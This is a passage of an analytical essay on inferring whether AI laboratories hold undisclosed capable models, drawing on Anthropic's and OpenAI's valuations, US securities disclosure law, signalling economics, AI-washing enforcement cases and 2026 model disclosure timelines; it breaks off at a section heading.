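People can also bet on a private company through derivatives, which are contracts that track its share price or valuation but don't give the buyer any shares. TheZvi used prediction markets this way to estimate that Anthropic lost about 4% of its value, or $60 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, on reports of its third-quarter revenue. These markets react much faster than funding rounds, but in this case they reacted to news that was already in the press.

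For OpenAI, the public record is thinner. In October 2025, its shareholders sold $6.6 billion of shares at a valuation of about $500 billion, according to tportal's *AI div spreman za izlazak na burzu?*. By March 2026, a funding round valued the company at $852 billion, and by November it was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Part of each increase is the newly invested money. Even so, the October valuation was badly out of date by the following spring, whether or not OpenAI had hidden capabilities.

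### Private estimates meet a public price

Anthropic's public offering provided a check on the private estimates. Investors had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion. On 2 November, the company published its third-quarter results, including an operating loss, and by 10 November investors reportedly saw $1.5 trillion as the top of the range. The Korea Times' *Anthropic eyes $1.4 tril. IPO valuation* (2026) attributes the decline to Anthropic's huge infrastructure commitments and recent swings in AI-related shares.

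Private quotes in October already implied a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the fall of $500 billion is weak evidence of a dramatic change in what investors believed about the company. Some people hoped for $2 trillion, which would have required a price of around $118 a share, but there is no sign in these quotes that anyone was paying that much.

Valuations can also differ because they count different shares. The $1.5 trillion includes employees' options and restricted shares. Without them, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at the same share price. An outsider who compared the two figures could mistake the difference for a fall in value of more than a quarter.

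Anthropic first offered its shares at $70 to $78, then sold 980 million of them at $83 on 18 November. They opened the next day at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to Gulf News' *AI giant Anthropic achieves historic $1.75 trillion valuation on first trading day*. The two October quotes were 12% and 7% below the first closing price, so they were fairly accurate for shares that hardly anyone could trade.

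Deliberate underpricing can explain the 17% gain over the offering price without any secret information. Jeff Zell, an analyst at IPO Boutique, said the company had asked for close to 20% less than the market expected so that investors could bid the price up. If $78 was 20% below what the market expected, the expected price was $97.50, almost exactly where the shares closed.

Anthropic's value moved more within the first day, falling by about $260 billion between the opening and the close. That is about five times the $50 billion secret in the earlier examples. Such a swing is unsurprising when only about 5% of the shares have been sold to the public and investors are still working out a price.

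The shares also did well compared with the market. By the time they began trading, the Nasdaq index had fallen more than 11% since early October, according to KRCU's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). If Anthropic's $85.10 quote had fallen in line with the index, it would have been about $76, and the first closing price was 28% above that. Meanwhile, the company had reported $10 billion of growth in its run rate during October, released new models and given ordinary investors their first chance to buy. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also said that week that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. Any of these could have raised the price even if Anthropic had no hidden model.

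## What companies may lawfully keep from investors

A listed laboratory doesn't usually have to tell its shareholders at once that it has a much stronger model in-house. US law prohibits the company from lying about the model, requires it to report certain matters on certain dates, and restricts trading by people who know the secret. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, explains that a company can otherwise keep a secret indefinitely, even one investors would want to know.

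### When a secret matters to investors

Information is *material* if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important to an investment decision. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v Levinson* (1988), in which a company publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks before agreeing to merge. Merger talks can collapse, just as a promising AI model may never go on sale. The Court said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its likely size relative to the company's business as a whole.

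Suppose an unreleased model has a 30% chance of going on sale and would then add $200 billion to its maker's value. The expected gain is $60 billion. That is 3.4% of Anthropic's $1.75 trillion value at its first close, but only 1.5% of the value of a $4 trillion company the size of Alphabet, so the same model could be material for Anthropic and not for the larger company. Judges don't literally do this calculation, and the Court refused to adopt a bright-line rule.

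The Court also said that a company's reasons for secrecy don't affect whether a fact is material, only whether the company has to disclose it. A company can therefore lawfully keep a model secret even when the model is clearly material.

The probability-and-size test came from an earlier case about Texas Gulf Sulphur, a mining company that found rich ore in Ontario in 1963. The company kept the discovery secret for months while it bought the surrounding land. An appeals court accepted the land purchases as a reason for the delay, but ruled against insiders who had bought shares in the meantime.

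### Silence, half-truths and denials

The main US rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, prohibits lies and misleading half-truths about material facts. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the rule also covers silence.

Macquarie's storage terminals held a fuel oil with about 3% sulphur. In 2016, a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% limit on sulphur in shipping fuel, starting in 2020. Macquarie didn't discuss the limit in its offering documents. In February 2018, Macquarie announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil had declined, and its shares fell about 41%. An investor sued, arguing that SEC rules had required the company to disclose the threat the limit posed to its business.

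The Court decided unanimously that investors can't sue under this part of Rule 10b-5 over a *pure omission*, even when another rule required disclosure. They can still sue over a *half-truth*, a true statement that misleads because of what it leaves out. The SEC can also enforce its own disclosure rules.

Suppose a laboratory sells model A and secretly has a much stronger model B. If it never discusses its best models, its silence is a pure omission. If it calls A "our most capable publicly available model", it is telling the truth, and anyone who notices the qualifier has a hint about B. If it tells investors that progress has slowed since A, it is probably telling a half-truth at best.

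Langevoort thinks the Court drew the line between omissions and half-truths in the wrong place. Investors who read a company's list of known threats will reasonably assume the list is complete, so he would treat leaving out a known threat as a half-truth. The Court left open whether Macquarie's statements were half-truths. If judges adopt Langevoort's view, leaving something out of an otherwise full report will become riskier, and outsiders will have more reason to trust that reports that seem complete are complete.

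It is also unclear whether a company may describe a risk as hypothetical after it has happened. For example, a laboratory might warn that its models "could" speed up its research when they already have. Langevoort argues that a company should disclose that such a risk has occurred. The Supreme Court heard a case against Facebook on this issue in 2024 but dismissed it without a ruling.

If someone asks about a secret model, the company can refuse to answer. Los Angeles Times (1988) quotes the *Basic* decision as treating "no comment" as generally equivalent to silence. But if a company denies false rumours and says "no comment" to true ones, outsiders will soon learn that "no comment" means the rumour is true. To avoid this, the company has to say "no comment" even when it has nothing to hide, so an outsider should check how it answered earlier questions before drawing conclusions from its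 latest answer.

### What a listed company must report, and when

Listed companies file an annual report and three quarterly ones. Under Item 303 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's instructions for these reports, companies must describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect, favourable or unfavourable, on revenue or income. A laboratory that expects much higher sales from a model next quarter may therefore have to describe the expected effect, though probably not the model's abilities. The rule is harder to apply to a model that only staff use. Under Item 105, companies must also describe the main risks of investing in them.

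Companies have up to 90 days to file, according to Langevoort, so a secret kept for only six weeks, as Mythos Preview was, can begin and end between reports.

Between regular reports, a company must file a current report (Form 8-K) within days of certain events, such as a merger, a change of auditor or a major contract outside its ordinary business. Finishing a powerful model isn't one of these events, though a company may choose to announce it on the form.

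Staying silent about a serious problem is riskier in a prospectus than in a quarterly report. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, investors can sue if a company leaves out a fact that the rules required it to include, even if it said nothing else on the subject. The difference is smaller for good news, because people who bought shares in a company with a valuable secret model got a bargain and have no loss to claim.

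### Telling a few people, or trading

*Regulation FD* (for "fair disclosure") stops listed companies from giving material secrets only to favoured investors. If a company shares such information with an analyst, a fund manager or a shareholder likely to trade, it has to tell the public at the same time, or promptly afterwards if the disclosure was accidental. The rule exempts disclosures to people who agree to keep the information confidential, and it doesn't generally cover conversations with customers, suppliers or safety evaluators. A listed laboratory can therefore let pilot users try an unreleased model without announcing the model publicly.

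Large investors can also learn secrets under confidentiality agreements. The Tech Portal reports that AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the company's public offering. Any of them could have seen unreleased work under such an agreement, but could not then have traded freely on what they learned.

Insiders who know a material secret must *disclose or abstain*, which means making it public before they trade or not trading. An ordinary employee has no authority to publish the company's secrets, so must abstain. As Langevoort explains, the Supreme Court held in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980) that this duty comes from a relationship of trust, not merely from knowing more than others. An outsider who works out from public records that a hidden model exists normally owes the company nothing and may trade. A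 laboratory employee who uses secrets from work to buy a chip supplier's shares may still break the law, because later cases treat misusing an employer's confidential information as fraud.

The same duty applies to a company trading its own shares. If Alphabet bought back shares while hiding a discovery that was material to it, it would profit at the expense of the shareholders who sold. A new buyback is therefore mild evidence that its lawyers know of no such discovery. An ongoing buyback is weaker evidence, because a company can set up a purchase plan in advance and keep buying under it regardless of what it learns later.

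Permission for employees to sell shares is stronger evidence against hidden bad news than against hidden good news. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's non-founder employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day of trading. The company would have been unwise to allow this if many of them knew about a serious undisclosed problem. But an employee who knew about a valuable secret could keep her shares.

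### What changed for Anthropic in November 2026

When Anthropic (2026) announced its public filing in October, it couldn't yet sell the shares because the registration statement had not taken effect. Its listing in November brought it under the rules for public companies. Until then, it was in the same position as OpenAI. The table shows how the rules differ for private, newly listed and long-listed companies.

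| Rule | OpenAI (private) | Anthropic (newly listed) | Alphabet (long listed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lies or misleading half-truths to investors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose or abstain | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Section 11 liability for a prospectus | Not before a public offering | Yes, for the November offering | Only when it makes a new public offering |
| Annual, quarterly and current reports | No | Yes | Yes |
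| Regulation FD | No | Yes | Yes |

Under the new duties, Anthropic's next regular report may not be due until the end of March 2027, over four months after the shares began trading. The prospectus already covers the period to 30 September, so the next report should be the annual one for 2026. On the prospectus cover, Anthropic describes itself as a non-accelerated filer, a category that normally has 90 days after the year ends to file.

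### What a company can leave out of its filings

Companies have to attach some important contracts to their filings, but Regulation S-K lets them black out terms that aren't material and that they customarily and actually keep private. They have to mark what they've removed, and SEC staff can ask for the full text. A laboratory could probably hide the price of each chip in a large compute contract, but not a clause that made a material payment depend on what its next model could do. Companies generally have to file ordinary business contracts only if they depend on them heavily, so many never appear.

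A company that submits a confidential draft prospectus has to publish it if the offering goes ahead, but can keep it private if it gives up its plans. Congress introduced these drafts in 2012 for smaller "emerging growth companies", and the SEC's staff later let other companies use them too. Anthropic didn't tick the emerging-growth box, so it relied on the wider policy.

Anthropic announced its draft registration statement under Rule 135, which allows a notice to include only a few basic facts about a planned offering. The notice couldn't have described an unreleased model, so the omission isn't evidence about whether Anthropic had one.

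The SEC has separate rules for government secrets. Rule 0-6 bars companies from including classified information in reports and other documents filed under the Exchange Act. Rule 171 does the same for prospectuses. It also requires the company to submit the material to the relevant agency before filing, and to file a statement from the agency in place of what it leaves out.

These two rules cover only information that a US government agency has classified under an executive order. A laboratory can't use them just because it considers its own model dangerous. They would matter more if the laboratory had built a model for an intelligence agency.

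Section 13(b)(3) of the Exchange Act can excuse a company from keeping accurate books and adequate accounting controls when it is working with a federal agency on national security. The agency's head must issue a specific written directive under the president's authority, and the directive expires after a year unless it is renewed in writing. The section does not generally permit companies to deceive investors, but it could make their accounts less reliable. If a directive let a laboratory disguise the cost of a secret government project, an outsider who tried to estimate that cost by subtracting known costs from the total could get the wrong answer.

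### Why silence isn't always bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman, in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom, in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), argued that companies should reveal good news even when the law doesn't make them. They assumed that a company can prove its claims at no cost and that investors know it has something to reveal.

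Suppose everyone knows that a laboratory has finished a model, but only the laboratory knows the model's value, which is equally likely to be $0, $20 billion, $40 billion, $60 billion, $80 billion or $100 billion. If the laboratory says nothing, investors will assume the average, $50 billion. A laboratory with a model worth $60 billion or more would do better by proving its value.

Investors will then realise that a silent laboratory's model is worth at most $40 billion, and the average for silent laboratories falls to $20 billion. The laboratory with a $40 billion model then wants to disclose its model's value. That lowers the average to $10 billion, so the laboratory with a $20 billion model discloses too. This continues until investors conclude that a silent laboratory has a worthless model. Economists call this *unraveling*.

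Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that unraveling stops early if disclosure reduces the company's value. An announcement might do this by prompting competitors to copy the laboratory's methods or regulators to restrict the model. The table gives the result for the same six models if the reduction is a fixed amount.

| Cost of announcing | Models that laboratories announce | Average value of an unannounced model |
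|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All except the worthless one | $0 |
| $35 billion | Those worth $80 billion or $100 billion | $30 billion |
| $60 billion | None | $50 billion |

If disclosure costs $35 billion, a laboratory with a $60 billion model would be left with $25 billion after announcing it, which is less than the $30 billion that investors assume if it stays silent. Even the best model, at $60 billion, isn't worth announcing, so investors learn nothing from a laboratory's silence.

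The best models may also be the most costly to announce, because they worry competitors and regulators most. Suppose announcing costs $80 billion for each of the two best models and $5 billion for each of the others. Only the laboratory with the $60 billion model then announces, because it keeps $55 billion, while investors value an unannounced model at $48 billion on average. A laboratory with a $100 billion model would keep only $20 billion by announcing it, so it stays silent, as does the laboratory with the second-best model.

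These examples assume that managers want the highest possible share price today, but undervaluation hurts owners mainly when shares are sold. Anthropic's offering of $81.3 billion was about 5.4% of its $1.5 trillion valuation. If it had been hiding a model worth $50 billion, its existing owners would have given new investors about $2.7 billion of that value. Secrecy would have made financial sense if announcing the model would have cost more than that. The loss would have been smaller in a quarter with few share sales.

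Real investors may not know that a new model exists. Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that unraveling can fail for this reason even when disclosure is free. A laboratory with a disappointing model can stay silent and pass for one with no new model.

### What to infer when a filing doesn't mention a model

A laboratory with no hidden model has nothing to disclose, so it will almost always be silent. One with a hidden model will often be silent too. If a laboratory with a hidden model stays silent 90% of the time, silence has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9 and lowers the estimated probability of a hidden model from 10% to about 9%.

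Silence is more informative when a specific rule would probably have required disclosure. Suppose an outsider sees a 10% chance that a laboratory has a model that will go on sale within weeks and greatly increase revenue. Perhaps only half of laboratories with such a model would leave its expected effect out of a prospectus, while those without one would have nothing to disclose. The omission then lowers the outsider's estimate to about 5%. For a model intended only for internal use, the same omission should change the estimate much less.

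Missing information can also have an ordinary explanation. Anthropic left third-quarter revenue out of the first public version of its prospectus, and National Law Review said it was plausible that the company hadn't finished its quarterly accounts. The figure appeared a week later. Under SEC rules, the June accounts would have gone out of date on 13 November, so Anthropic had to add the September figures to sell shares after that.

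A change in a company's wording can be more revealing than silence. If a laboratory calls its public model "our most capable model" in several filings and then changes this to "our most capable publicly available model", it may have built a better one, although its lawyers may have added the words as a precaution. Courts disagree about whether a company must update a statement that was true when it was made, so an old claim about a company's best model may no longer be true.

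## Exaggeration in what investors are told

When a laboratory does talk to investors about its models, it usually has shares to sell or a share price to support. An outsider therefore has to ask how likely it would be to say the same thing if the claim were false.

### When a claim carries information

A statement is *cheap talk* if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that cheap talk can still be informative when speaker and listener want similar things, but becomes less informative as their interests diverge. A ship's lookout has no reason to lie to the captain about rocks. A company selling shares wants buyers to think highly of it whatever the truth is, so buyers learn almost nothing when it calls its models remarkable.

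A *costly signal* is an action that is harder or more expensive for those who lack the quality they claim to have. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of hiring, a degree can reveal an applicant's ability even if she learned nothing useful at university, because less able people find it harder to get one. Letting an independent evaluator test a model and publish the results is a better signal of capability than an expensive launch event, because a laboratory with a weak model has much more to lose from published tests but can pay for the same event.

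The threat of a penalty can also make words costly. A dishonest company gains from a false claim when

extra money raised > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

Suppose a false claim would bring in $10 million and exposure would cost the company $50 million. If the chance of exposure is 10%, the expected cost is $5 million, so the company would profit on average from lying. At a 40% chance, the expected cost rises to $20 million, which is more than the claim would bring in.

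A laboratory's claim to have a capability is stronger evidence when laboratories without it fear being caught exaggerating. Suppose an outsider puts the chance that a laboratory has the capability at 10%, and 90% of laboratories that have it say so. If 80% of those without it also say they have it, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, and the claim raises the outsider's estimate to 11%. If fear of exposure reduces that 80% to 10%, the likelihood ratio is 9, and the claim raises the estimate to 50%.

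| Where the claim appears | Penalty if it is false | How easily anyone can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Press interview | Fraud rules apply if it misleads investors, but speakers can stay vague | With difficulty, because it contains few figures |
| Funding presentation | Fraud liability, including criminal charges | Investors can ask for data and demonstrations, but outsiders rarely see it |
| Earnings call | Fraud liability, with protection for many forecasts | Analysts ask questions, and new results follow each quarter |
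| Prospectus | The company can be liable even for an honest mistake | Auditors examine the annual accounts and SEC staff question the text, but nobody has to test the models |

A revenue figure in a prospectus therefore deserves much more trust than one in an interview. The difference is smaller for a claim about what a model can do, because the company may be the only one to have tested the model.

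AI itself has made persuasive claims easier to write. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that a sophisticated description of a company's AI now takes almost the same effort to produce whether or not the AI is any good. In experiments reported in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, employers and start-up investors judged people 4% to 9% less accurately when those people could use ChatGPT. But their judgement of people from non-English-speaking countries improved, so easier writing doesn't always hide ability.

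### Why the law tolerates vague optimism

American courts call vague praise *puffery* and usually dismiss lawsuits over it, because a reasonable investor wouldn't rely on a word like "revolutionary". A company therefore takes little legal risk by saying that its model will transform science. But if it says that the model completed 90% of a set of tasks without human help, that is a factual claim that someone could prove false.

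In 1995, Congress gave forecasts their own protection, a *safe harbour* for companies that already report to the SEC. Investors can't win a lawsuit over such a company's forecast if the company identified it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. They also lose if they can't prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. Executives read out a warning about "forward-looking statements" at the start of earnings calls to get this protection.

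The safe harbour doesn't cover initial public offerings, companies that don't yet report to the SEC, or figures in financial statements. It also doesn't prevent the SEC from bringing its own case. Anthropic therefore had less protection for forecasts in its prospectus than Alphabet has for forecasts on an earnings call, and OpenAI's presentations to private investors fall outside the safe harbour too. Under an older doctrine called *bespeaks caution*, courts can excuse a forecast in an offering if specific warnings accompanied it. A company going public still has a legal reason to make few forecasts.

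### What companies have claimed about their AI

*AI-washing* means making false or exaggerated claims to investors about how a company uses AI or what its AI can do. The table summarises seven US cases. Its account of what was true in each case comes from the authorities, and several defendants settled without admitting anything.

| Company | What it claimed | What the authorities say was true | Outcome |
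|---|---|---|---|
| Delphia | It used AI and clients' data to choose investments | It didn't | $225,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Global Predictions | It was the first regulated AI financial adviser | The claim was false | $175,000 penalty, 2024 |
| Presto | Its own AI took drive-through orders without human staff | Another company's AI ran the early units, and people helped with most later orders | SEC order without a fine, 2025 |
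| Nate | AI completed 93% to 97% of online purchases | Contract workers handled the vast majority | Civil and criminal charges, 2025 |
| GenesisAI | Its AI marketplace would earn up to $250 million by 2024 and had a waitlist | The marketplace was never viable and there was no waitlist | Settlement, August 2026 |
| Cryptoaiml | Its AI trading signals were 98% accurate | It had no real platform and made no trades | SEC lawsuit, September 2026 |
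| TSAI Pro | Investors could rent AI bots for guaranteed profits | The bots didn't exist | SEC lawsuit, September 2026 |

The SEC fined two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, a combined $400,000 over their AI claims, according to Reuters' *US SEC fines two investment advisers over AI claims* (2024). Presto, a restaurant technology company that had been listed on Nasdaq, made misleading statements about its AI product from November 2021 to May 2023, according to *SEC Enforcement Announces First “AI Washing” Case Against a Public Company* (2025). Its settlement was non-monetary (Perera, 2025, *SEC Says Restaurant Tech Co. Misled Investors On AI Product*).

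A demonstration is good evidence only if someone other than the company controls it. The most useful example is Nate, a shopping app. *Was the AI in the Code, or Just in the Valuation?* (Nisli, 2026) describes the SEC's allegation that engineers processed orders by hand while investors watched what they thought was AI. The founder raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2022. A news report exposed the human workers in June 2022, and the company failed to close its next round.

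The penalties vary widely. GenesisAI raised more than $5.3 million from over 4,000 people, and its founder agreed to pay about $109,000, according to the SEC's *GenesisAI Corp. and Archil Cheishvili* (2026). That is about 2% of the money raised. A federal court sentenced the founder of PGI Global to 20 years in prison. He had raised about $198 million for an AI trading platform that didn't exist and taken more than $57 million for himself. The difference seems to reflect the theft much more than the exaggeration about AI.

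The SEC brought no cases focused on AI claims in the first half of 2026, then three in August and September, according to Legal 500's *Three New SEC Cases Show Continued Scrutiny Of AI-washing Claims* (2026). Two of the three were simple frauds. The people behind Cryptoaiml allegedly impersonated advisers from real financial firms and took $12.5 million from over 300 investors (Romero, *Fake signals, frozen accounts*, 2026).

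None of these companies was a frontier laboratory, but that doesn't mean laboratories never exaggerate. It is much easier to prove that a trading bot doesn't exist than that a laboratory exaggerated how good its model was.

Private lawsuits are more common. Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) counts 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, compared with 16 in all of 2025, 15 in 2024 and seven in 2023. Six of the 15 suits in 2026 concerned data centres or hardware, so the total overstates the number of suits about exaggerated AI. The defendants in the 2026 AI-related suits lost $385 billion of market value when the disputed periods ended, 73% of the total for all securities class actions in those six months. That figure measures falls in share prices, and no court has decided that false claims caused them.

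### AI talk compared with practice

Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, tested whether companies that talk about AI go on to invest in it. The study compared managers' remarks on earnings calls with the share of staff whose résumés described AI jobs, at 721 US companies outside the technology sector from 2016 to 2024. Companies that began to talk more about AI didn't go on to employ more AI specialists, even over two years. Employing specialists predicted more AI patents and more valuable ones, while talking about AI predicted neither.

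In a later version of the work, Li found that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk was associated with an extra return of 0.2% over three days, followed by a loss that reached 1.9% within a year. The same increase in AI staff was associated with a gain of 9.3% after 12 months. Managers talked much more about AI on calls held less than a week before their company sold new shares, but the company did not hire more specialists. Investors rewarded AI talk on these calls about seven times as strongly as at other times.

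The result held whether the study measured talk about current AI projects, as in its first version, or talk about plans, as in the later one. However, it relies on résumés, which miss some staff. Companies that talked more about AI also had more AI staff, because large, well-funded companies had more of both. Talk may therefore help an outsider guess which companies are serious about AI, but not notice when a company becomes more serious about it.

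Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, report a similar lack of connection between talk and investment at about 2,300 Chinese companies. They classify a quarterly observation as AI-washing if the company's talk is in the top 30% for its industry and its later investment is in the bottom half. This covers 12.4% of observations, but 15% would meet both conditions by chance if talk and investment were unrelated, so the figure doesn't show that 12.4% were deceptive. Their investment measure also includes pay for technical research staff in general, not just AI specialists.

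Written disclosures about AI have become vaguer. *The AI Disclosure Paradox* (Karasan, 2026) examined 33,064 SEC filings by companies that had belonged to the S&P 500. Passages about AI rose from 29 per 100 filings in 2017–2022 to 185 in 2023–2025. Passages reporting AI that the company used rose from about 8 to 25, but their share fell from 26% to 13%. Most of the extra text was general discussion, not plans or trials. Karasan classified the passages with a language model and corrected the results using 1,000 passages that a person had checked.

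Executives also talk mostly about AI's future benefits. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) analyses 490,000 earnings calls and finds that about 95% of the sentences linking AI to productivity concern future gains. CIO Dive reports that the figure is about 75% for other talk about productivity.

Li, like Wen and Guo, left out technology companies, so neither study can show how much frontier laboratories exaggerate. But a laboratory about to sell shares has the same incentive to exaggerate as the companies in Li's sample, so an outsider should be most sceptical of its claims in the weeks before a funding round or public offering.

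### Scoring Anthropic's forecasts

In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on a presentation Anthropic had prepared for investors. In it, the company described a future model called Claude-Next and made several predictions that outsiders can compare with later events.

| Forecast in 2023 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Raise up to $5 billion within two years | Amazon alone had agreed to invest $8 billion by November 2024 | Exceeded |
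| Spend $1 billion over 18 months on the new model | Anthropic hasn't published the cost | Unknown |
| Train it with about 10²⁵ operations | Anthropic's compute bill for the first half of 2026 would have bought over 100 times as many | Almost certainly reached, date unknown |
| Make it ten times as capable as the strongest AI of 2023 | Nobody has an agreed unit of capability | Impossible to score |
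| The companies with the best models of 2025–26 will be too far ahead for others to catch | The forecast concerns the models that come afterwards | Too early to score |

Outsiders can judge with confidence only the presentation's forecast about money, and the presentation was itself an attempt to raise that money. An investor in 2023 would have cared more about whether the model would be ten times as capable, but Anthropic could have claimed that almost any good model met that forecast.

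Anthropic's revenue figures are easier to check. In June 2026, Augment, which provides data on private shares, collected the figures that had reached the press from Anthropic's investors. Understanding AI (2026) gives the later figures, based on the public prospectus.

| 2026 | Before the filing | Later accounts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-quarter revenue | $4.8 billion, reported | $4.7 billion | Actual figure 2% lower |
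| Second-quarter revenue | $10.9 billion, projected | $11.6 billion | Actual figure 6% higher |
| Second-quarter operating result | $559 million profit, projected | A profit, the company's first | Right direction |

Rounding could explain most of the first difference. The projection for the second quarter was slightly too cautious, though Anthropic may already have known its sales for part of the quarter when it made the projection. Anthropic also warned investors that later quarters might not be profitable, and Rijo reports that it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

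The company had good reason to be accurate. It submitted its first draft prospectus at the start of June, so any exaggeration would soon have appeared beside the official figures. Nobody can yet check OpenAI's figures this way. *The Information* reported first-quarter revenue of roughly $5.7 billion and an operating margin of about −122%, which implies a loss of about $7 billion.

### Why accurate revenue doesn't prove capability

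Anthropic's accuracy about revenue is a reason to trust its next revenue figure, but a much weaker reason to believe its claims about its models. Revenue is measured in a set unit under accounting rules, and everyone will know the true figure by a certain date. A company that exaggerates what its models can do may still report its sales honestly, because it would get caught if it didn't.

Suppose laboratories report revenue accurately 99% of the time if they describe their models fairly, and 95% of the time if they exaggerate. The likelihood ratio is then 1.04, so an accurate revenue figure is almost no evidence that a laboratory's capability claims are true.

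A company can also have real sales without the AI capability it claims. If the allegations against Nate are true, people rather than AI completed its customers' purchases. Conversely, revenue growth could slow at a company whose unreleased models are improving quickly. This could happen to Anthropic if demand for its coding tool and other products is nearing saturation, a possibility Understanding AI raises.

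### Whether warnings of danger are promotion

Critics often describe frontier laboratories' warnings of catastrophe as advertising, partly because danger makes a technology sound powerful. Fear of future systems can also distract customers from the faults of present ones, and any strict safety rules that follow may be harder for smaller competitors to afford.

Critics can point to GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the full version for fear of misuse, which attracted enormous publicity. It released the full version that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics can also point to what laboratories do after issuing warnings. For example, Business Today notes that Anthropic launched a new model even though Amodei had called for slower releases.

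However, warnings hurt the companies that issue them by giving regulators a reason to restrict the product, frightening some customers, and providing quotations for future lawsuits. Drug companies don't usually promote a medicine by stressing that it could kill people. People with nothing to sell have given the same warnings, and some researchers did so decades before these companies existed. Defenders of Amodei could add that a laboratory that slowed down alone might lose its place to a less careful one.

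Both sides can be partly right, because a company may sincerely believe a warning that also helps its sales. Its motive doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and an outsider looking for hidden capability can learn more from the actions that accompany the warning. Almost any laboratory would give a general warning, but withholding a finished model from general sale, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, means giving up revenue. That makes it stronger evidence, though still imperfect, since a restricted release can make customers more eager and a laboratory short of chips may have had little computing capacity to sell.

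### Reasons to make a model sound weaker

A laboratory that fears regulators and competitors can stay silent about its AI, but it can also understate the capabilities of the AI it does discuss. It may also do this because the public might object to a system that could replace many jobs. A laboratory that has promised stronger safeguards above a certain level of capability has a reason to judge that its new model is just below that level.

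A laboratory could therefore tell investors that its model will soon do a researcher's job and tell regulators that it is a helpful assistant. An outsider who finds both statements learns more from the contradiction than from either statement alone, because the laboratory has probably misled at least one audience.

It is harder for a laboratory to exaggerate in public than in private. Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989 that unverifiable claims made to two audiences at once can be credible even when private claims to either would not be. A laboratory that exaggerates in a public filing may attract investors but also alarm regulators, while one that plays down its model reassures regulators but disappoints investors. A public capability claim therefore deserves more trust than the same claim in a private presentation to investors. However, the two pressures rarely balance exactly,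 and just before a share sale the laboratory probably cares more about investors.

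## Testing the signals on models that were later disclosed

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed three models that they had used privately and that were much more capable than their earlier ones. They are Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra and an unnamed OpenAI model that, according to the company, solved a famous problem about fluids. Comparing the dates the companies gave with financial records from the time is a small test of the signals.

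### When each model stopped being secret

| 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's mathematics model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known internal use | 24 February | No date given, but by 1 August | 1 September, four days after training began |
| First leak or hint | 26 March | Anonymous press report, around 1 August | Possibly 1 September |
| Disclosure | 7 April | 1 August (name), 7 August (hacking ability) | 8 September |
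| Release | 7 April, to selected partners only | 3 September | None confirmed |
| Known use before disclosure | 42 days | Unknown | 7 days |

Mythos Preview has the clearest dates, though 24 February is only when widespread internal use began. Anthropic had seen early signs during training that the model would be very capable, so before allowing that use it spent 24 hours reviewing whether the model might damage internal systems. Some staff knew earlier, and the investors whose funding round Anthropic announced on 12 February could in principle have heard something, though there is no evidence that they did. The public learned of the model on 26 March, when Fortune (2026) reported on the draft blog post that Anthropic had left in a searchable data store. Anthropic then confirmed it was testing the model with early customers and called it "a step change".

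OpenAI first named Astra in the third paragraph of a post about mathematics, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. Gizmodo noticed the announcement there and also cites an anonymously sourced story in *The Information* about the model's ability to do "long-running" work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says in its internal deployment section that the company began restricting new Astra models to limited use before giving them to staff more widely as coding agents. The card gives no date for either stage, so outsiders cannot tell how long Astra was secret.

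OpenAI disclosed one of Astra's abilities about a day after recognising it. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had concluded the night before that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking ability. A model at that level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The conclusion rested partly on tests from the previous few days. Only the price of something that trades continuously could have reflected the news before the announcement.

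The mathematics model was secret for about 11 days. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) says that training began on 28 August. On 1 September, the company started the model on several famous unsolved problems, including whether the equations that describe moving fluids can break down. The model had an answer on 5 September, and OpenAI published it three days later. It described the model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", which had been on sale for less than a week.

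OpenAI may have given an earlier hint in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it said on 1 September that it had restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August. The matching date suggests that this run produced the mathematics model, but OpenAI doesn't say so. It's also unclear whether OpenAI has released that model. It launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) doesn't identify it as the model behind the mathematics.

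### What the financial record showed at the time

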